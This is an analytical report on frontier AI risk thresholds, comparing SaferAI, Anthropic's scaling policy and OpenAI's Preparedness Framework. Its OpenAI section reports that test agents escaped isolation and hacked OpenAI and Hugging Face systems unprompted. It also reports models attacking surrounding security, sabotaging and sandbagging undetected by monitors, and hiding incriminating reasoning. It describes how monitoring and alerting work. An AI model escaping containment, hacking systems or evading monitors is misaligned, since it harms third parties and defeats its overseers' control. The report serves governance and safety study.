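In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) include safeguards in the calculation. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They pair a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign of danger such as a test score, with a *key control indicator*, a measurable sign of how well safeguards work. If a model reaches a given level on the risk indicator, its safeguards must reach a corresponding level on the control indicator.

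In the ransomware example, suppose a much better model lets criminals spread through every network they enter. Their success rate would double from 10% to 20%. If safeguards denied useful help to half of the criminals, the average would be

½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%,

which is exactly at the limit. The developer could therefore release this model only if its safeguards stopped at least half of the criminals. The tolerable risk, the capability and the strength of the safeguards are linked, so that fixing any two determines the third. If the developer can't make the safeguards strong enough, Campos and colleagues say that it must put development on hold.

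They recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, when a delay costs less. To connect test scores with real harm, they suggest a Delphi survey, the method used to set the eye-disease detector's thresholds. Experts might judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of infecting a large company by ten percentage points.

The control indicator may be the hardest part to measure. A laboratory can count how many harmful requests a model refuses, but that count does not measure how many criminals are stopped, because a determined criminal will rephrase the request or try another model.

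Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the tolerable risk, and developers should publish their own in the meantime. Their illustrative limit is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit is more lenient than it sounds, because over ten years it would allow a 65% chance of at least one such event (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

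Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed intolerable-risk thresholds in 2025. They argued that capability tests were not enough and that thresholds should account for a range of threats and their effects. Ziosi and colleagues note that the proposals also covered discrimination, deception and socioeconomic harm. Capability tests are badly suited to such harms. For example, almost any model that can rank job applicants can do so unfairly, and a test of how well it ranks them may not reveal unfair rankings.

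Jackson and colleagues, from the same Berkeley centre, adapted one of these thresholds for cyberattacks. They object that companies treat a capability threshold as a strict line between safe and risky models. They propose using a **Bayesian network**, a diagram of linked variables in which new evidence about one changes the estimated probabilities of the others.

Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model gives ransomware gangs expert-level help, which would raise their success rate by ten percentage points. Otherwise, it would raise the rate by one point. The expected rise is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 points. The model then passes a difficult hacking test, which 90% of expert-level models would pass but only 30% of weaker ones. The chance that it gives expert-level help is now

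(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%,

and the expected rise is 4.9 points, just within the limit of five. A full network would combine many such links, covering matters such as the number of attackers and the quality of defences.

The advantage is that everyone can see which assumptions produced the result and how much each one matters. In this case, if 25% of weaker models would pass the test rather than 30%, the expected rise becomes 5.3 points and the model is over the limit. Experts could easily disagree about the pass rate by five percentage points.

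Jackson and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to sell products. Researchers also have no objective record of intolerable risks against which to check a network. The paper's sample threshold still includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", wording that Jackson and colleagues concede shares some of the faults they criticise in company policies. Such a network can improve an estimate of risk, but they say that defining "intolerable" is "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

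### Marks for twelve company policies

In December 2025 SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the policies that followed the Seoul summit. It covered 12 companies, including two that were not among the original 16 signatories. The figures below come from a version revised in 2026.

The assessment used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. For each criterion, a policy could receive 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A mark of 50% meant decent information with important gaps. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher marked the first three areas, another marked governance, and two more checked all the marks for consistency.

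Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice in the industry on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The marks for stating a risk tolerance were among the worst. Meta came first with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

| What the policy should do | Best mark | Other companies |
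|---|---|---|
| Describe the maximum acceptable risk, at least in words | Meta, 75% | Seven others scored 25% or more |
| Express it as probability and severity | Meta, OpenAI and Magic, 10% | None did better |
| Show that the company sought outside guidance on it | Google DeepMind, 10% | Almost all scored 0% |

Companies were more willing to describe a catastrophe than to state what probability of one they would accept. xAI's policy refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither policy gives a probability. The ransomware example would probably fall outside both definitions because it consists of many separate attacks costing $5 million each.

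The last row of the table concerns the promise to set thresholds with input from trusted actors and to explain how. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the published policies. Companies may have consulted their governments privately, but readers of those policies can't tell whether they did. The written policies also weaken the promise to stop if safeguards fail. No company scored above 50% for a commitment to halt development, and xAI says only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down.

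The scores are low partly because of the standard SaferAI chose. It calls its criteria aspirational and based them on the framework by Campos and colleagues, which draws on aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI also disclosed in the paper that it had helped G42, which came third, write its policy. Other evaluators rank the companies differently because they look at more than the policies. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind.

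The marks are also weak evidence of how well a policy works. A company could earn a good mark for a clear threshold that is far too high, and a company with a good policy could ignore it. The evaluation is more reliable on what policies leave out, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability. Some policies have since changed. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026.

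### Measuring risk against rivals

Even a developer with a precise limit has to decide what to compare its model with. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated AI phishing persuaded 54% of targets to click, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Human experts did about as well as the AI. The AI added 42 percentage points compared with traditional phishing, but almost nothing compared with human experts. It would also add nothing compared with an equally capable rival model.

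Companies make this choice in different ways. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon compares its models with published research and existing tools, and Microsoft also counts models that anyone can download. Meta asks whether a model enables something "net new", taking other frontier models into account. OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, though both promised to stay more cautious than the rival.

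Small increases in risk can add up. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each model raises the success rate of ransomware attacks by two percentage points over the previous company's model. If each company allows an increase of five points over the best model already available, every release stays within the limit, even though the success rate rises by ten points in total.

| Release | Success rate | Rise over the previous model | Rise since the start | Added damage a year |
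|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 2 points | 2 points | $200 million |
| Second | 14% | 2 points | 4 points | $400 million |
| Third | 16% | 2 points | 6 points | $600 million |
| Fourth | 18% | 2 points | 8 points | $800 million |
| Fifth | 20% | 2 points | 10 points | $1 billion |

By the fifth release, the added damage is twice the $500 million that each company considers tolerable, yet no company has broken its own rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and warns that a single irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone else. Koessler and colleagues add that companies might even include rivals' expected releases in the baseline, in which case each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

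Comparison with existing technology can avoid this problem. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the best existing one, so small increases can't accumulate as they do in the example.

Developers have a reasonable case for using marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could hold back careful companies while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a standard set in 2023 may become outdated. Google says some of its safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, a company that withholds its own may prevent few attacks.

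That argument works better for a single decision than as a rule for the industry. A fifth company can truthfully say that its model adds little, but only because four others have already made the same argument. A second model can also add danger without being more capable if, for example, it is cheaper or easier to misuse.

A fixed baseline would reveal the problem at the third release, when the total rise passes five points. But the third company could fairly object to stopping, since its model adds no more risk than the first one did. Companies could publish both the rise over the best available model and the rise since a fixed date. Everyone could then see the total rise, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the tolerable risk among competitors. The Frontier Model Forum says a common approach to baselines would help, and that decisions about acceptable risk need public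 discussion and suitable governance.

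## Anthropic's scaling policy: a limit rewritten by its author

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, becoming the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. The policy earned the highest mark in SaferAI's assessment of December 2025, but two months later Anthropic replaced it with one that no longer promised a pause if safeguards fell behind. In November 2026 the company announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, under a definition it had last changed in July.

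### The original bargain

The first policy made conditional commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 protecting more capable models against misuse and theft. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined the levels up to ASL-3 in detail but left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

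The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or already had the required safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the arrangement as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model that passed a certain point unless the company could be certain that the model was safe.

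Version 2 of the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's marginal risk would then be small. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

The scaling policy changed what Anthropic built, but the company also kept revising the policy's terms. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic developed classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and it activated the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

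| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets the first thresholds and safety levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; replaces fixed tests with an overall argument that a model is safe |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Drops sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
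| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; lets fewer staff see unredacted reports |

Some of these changes followed lapses. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. But Version 2.0 changed both rules to fit what Anthropic had managed to do, by doubling the interval between tests and dropping the fixed margin.

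The timing of version 2.2 is more awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard the same month it first applied the standard. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, rather than from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That argument is plausible, and Anthropic published its reasoning.

### Plans for one company, advice for the rest

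Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can recommend safeguards for developers that differ greatly from those Anthropic plans for itself. One threshold concerns models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. The policy recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require the second-highest of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more kinds of use. Under the earlier policy, a model that crossed a higher threshold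 would have needed a higher level of safeguards before release.

Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and some are careless, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

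Two kinds of document are meant to compensate for the weaker promises. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". By April 2026 Anthropic had achieved two of them, launching a set of security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can't easily tell from such milestones whether the models have become safer.

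Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. This partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry about risk creep, because readers should learn about the total risk as well as the increase. But the policy sets no limit on the total risk.

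### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do useful safety research.

Suppose a careful company adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of a catrastrophe, and a careless rival adds 2. If the careful company pauses and the rival doesn't change, the total falls from 2.5 points to 2. The pause makes things worse only if it increases the risk from the rival by more than half a point, perhaps because customers and researchers move there. That could happen, but it is hard to measure in advance, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". An executive put the argument more bluntly to TIME, according to Semafor, saying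 it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The thresholds had also proved harder to apply than Anthropic expected. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported left the question open, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had taken precautions anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking governments and competitors to do the same. Anthropic also says that American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and that no company could meet the highest safety levels alone. RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

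Strict triggers can also distort the judgement about whether a model has reached them, because the people assessing a company's main product have a strong reason to answer "no" if a "yes" would stop its release. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the existing threshold for AI research. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Milder consequences make it easier for a company to admit that it has crossed a threshold, but they also make the admission less useful to everyone else.

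Critics reply that a commitment is worth having only if the company keeps it when it would rather not. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it, though he would like companies to honour their thresholds even then. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, so he objects more to unreliable rules than to bad intentions.

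GovAI thinks Risk Reports and the Roadmap make Anthropic more transparent, though both rely largely on the company's own reporting. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave commitments in its policy that it would not follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and says the overall effect depends on what they and Anthropic do next.

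Anthropic was unusually open about the change and its reasons. It cites competition and weak regulation as reasons for dropping the pause, but a voluntary pause would have mattered most under those conditions, since the public would have needed the promise less if regulation had been effective.

### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI research. In 2025, the lower of its two thresholds was met if an AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under version 3.4, one way to meet the threshold is for models to be able to replace *all* of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The policy no longer includes the entry-level test, which in February Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models met. A separate threshold now covers the danger that AI inside a company might sabotage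 the company's work.

The other way to meet the threshold is "dramatic acceleration". This requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

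"Double the rate of progress" means two years' progress in one. The policy's example starts with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Because each year's gain multiplies the last, two such years produce

9 × 9 = 81.

A developer must therefore achieve an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling the usual gain to 18-fold would raise the rate of progress to only about 1.3 times normal. The test is harder still if AI speeds up only the algorithms. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in one year, an improvement that normally takes three years.

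Version 3.0 left it unclear whether progress or the researchers' productivity had to double. Version 3.1 specified progress, which doesn't always double when productivity does.

Under version 3.4, the threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, but progress is no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic reasons that the trend might continue, with AI making up for whatever is slowing progress down. It wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI faster still.

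This is a sensible definition of an explosion in progress, but it defines lost control less well. In the chip shortage, AI would contribute as much to progress as everything else combined, and the company's staff might understand much less of their own research than before.

### From "not yet" to "met"

METR had doubted Anthropic's assessments of automated research since the first Risk Report in February 2026. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought its sample and questions provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

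In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

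METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. No available method could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

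METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The study compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

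| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not apply to messier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's latest internal models to the public ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

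METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how one reads the definition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the current rate with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the line. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted study.) But the policy also requires double the rate that Anthropic would expect *now* without AI. If progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, and

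2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7,

which falls short. If the overall rate were 3, the same sum would give 2.1, which passes. METR's range covers both.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus of 26 October warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, as Zinner reports, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based the announcement on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of progress, not on its observations of current models. The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's future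 progress.

A company has good reason to act on expectations. Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for proof will act too late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test scores. Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

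### What the threshold triggers

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. The policy lists several things that the company will do:

- carry out ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their inner workings
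- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes
- report on all this, with a review by at least one outside expert

Most of these were already goals in the Roadmap that Anthropic published in February, so crossing the line adds little to the company's existing plans. The recommendations for the industry are far stricter. They call for a strong argument that no users, even ones backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards should also hold against malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

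The outside review may be the most valuable new duty, but the policy is ambiguous about when it is required. The detailed rules require a review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic based its November decision on expected progress, so it could argue that no existing model qualifies. The promise to delay if Anthropic is well ahead would apply sooner, because it also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop", but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

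In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November, so Anthropic had not rewritten the threshold again since announcing that it had met it. Its next Risk Report is due by February 2027.

### Who approves, redacts and revises

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, only after approving the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must also approve it.

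The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the date it takes effect and list what has changed. It doesn't have to consult anyone outside the company.

The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan. If he is right, Anthropic is telling investors that it needs the same development its threshold treats as a danger.

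Anthropic can redact a public report for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and other staff with ordinary clearance see a lightly redacted version. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

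Reviewers in a formal external review see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. They must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings on the report's reasoning and redactions without revealing confidential details. METR (2026) had already done a similar review in March, using an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

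METR had extensive data for the November study of acceleration, but not unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

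That is a respectable reason, since publishing the methods could speed up the race that the policy is meant to make safer. But the public still has to take METR's word for the acceleration and Anthropic's for the forecast. Mowshowitz praises the company for allowing the study but thinks Congress should see the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

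## OpenAI's Astra: what happened when a model reached the top threshold

Anthropic's policy doesn't require a pause when the company meets its threshold for AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was stricter as written. If a model reached the top level, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified which safeguards would be sufficient. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. Two days later, it released Astra with added safeguards.

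### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

The framework could also require OpenAI to act on a forecast. In one of its examples, OpenAI predicts that a model will reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can reduce the risk to high, and an outside auditor checks the safeguards before the model reaches the threshold.

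The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the top two levels, *High* and *Critical*. A *High* model significantly increases an existing danger, while a *Critical* one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger.

| Level | Threshold for cybersecurity | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Secure the model during development and add safeguards against misuse before release |
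| Critical | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Add safeguards during development too, and "halt further development" until it has specified standards for them |

The revision made the Critical threshold easier to reach. The 2023 version had required a model to exploit flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could do. The revision also replaced the fixed ceilings on remaining risk with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI called its old method, which repeated the capability tests on the safeguarded model, "flawed". This criticism was reasonable, because a model that refuses test questions may still help an attacker who words them differently. But the new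 wording doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it argued that the safeguard sections generally didn't specify how much assurance was required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This gap was widest for Critical, the top threshold, because the framework gave examples of safeguards only for High. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

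OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether safeguards are good enough. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership makes recommendations. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### The break-in and the August warning

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got past the controls that isolated them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

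Astra had no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical. A model below the top threshold had therefore caused real harm during testing, before any decision about release. OpenAI was not monitoring it at the time. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that chooses its precautions according to a model's measured capabilities will take too few if it underestimates those capabilities.

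OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that, without waiting for proof, it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty about its AI research threshold in February and concluded that its model had not crossed it.

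OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that the largest planned training run was on hold and that many other Astra workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Detectors now checked the models' internal activity continuously and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

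A dangerous process could therefore run for up to an hour after the first flag, which is a long time for software that can act in seconds. Monitoring also added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover these safeguards and better reflect what future models could do.

### From finding to release

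OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI published only a few examples, which leaves some doubt about whether Astra met it. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious classification.

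OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something on its own. To make criminal use harder, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests using *jailbreaks* (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

Those figures are less reassuring for an attacker who keeps trying. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

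1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

For Sol it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, though, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that screens for misuse and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. It also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, with a programme for defenders planned for later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

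Against the second danger, OpenAI relied mainly on *alignment*, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and checked whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but by the rule of three, even 300 tests without an attempt could not rule out a true rate of up to 1%. At that rate, a company running thousands of agents could still see many attempts.

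Monitoring was the second layer of defence, and Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published with the release on 3 September, disclosed that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide. But a monitor matters most when alignment has failed, and a misaligned model might try to hide without being told to.

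Outside tests raised doubts about the first layer too. On 28 September Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jasper Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", and its own tests supported this. The results probably disagree because they depend on which situations testers choose.

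### Promise and conduct

The 2025 framework was in force when Astra reached the threshold, so it is the fairest standard for judging what OpenAI did.

| What the framework said | What OpenAI did | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development until standards for Critical safeguards exist | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls, but continued other Astra work | Partly |
| Protect a Critical model during development | Isolated it, encrypted saved copies and monitored its use of tools | Largely |
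| Update the framework before any model becomes Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a revision on 18 August, then rated Astra Critical under the existing version | No |
| Release the model only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Judged on 1 September that they did | Yes, by its own judgement |
| Publish test results and the reasons for release | Published both, including the finding that Astra was harder to monitor | Yes |

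On a favourable reading, the threshold worked. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, rebuilt its research systems and accepted a large computing bill. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI also didn't invoke the clause that let it relax its safeguards if a rival was less careful.

Not all of this was due to the threshold. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI attributed its slower pace in August to both events. The clearest effects of the threshold are the extra controls on Astra itself, such as monitoring whenever it used tools. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have done considerably less.

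On a critical reading, OpenAI changed the consequences of reaching the limit after a model had reached it. "Halt further development" became a pause only for work that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI restarted the largest run before confirming that Astra was Critical, and released the model to the public 27 days after the first warning. The 2023 version would have required OpenAI to reduce Astra's risk to medium before releasing it.

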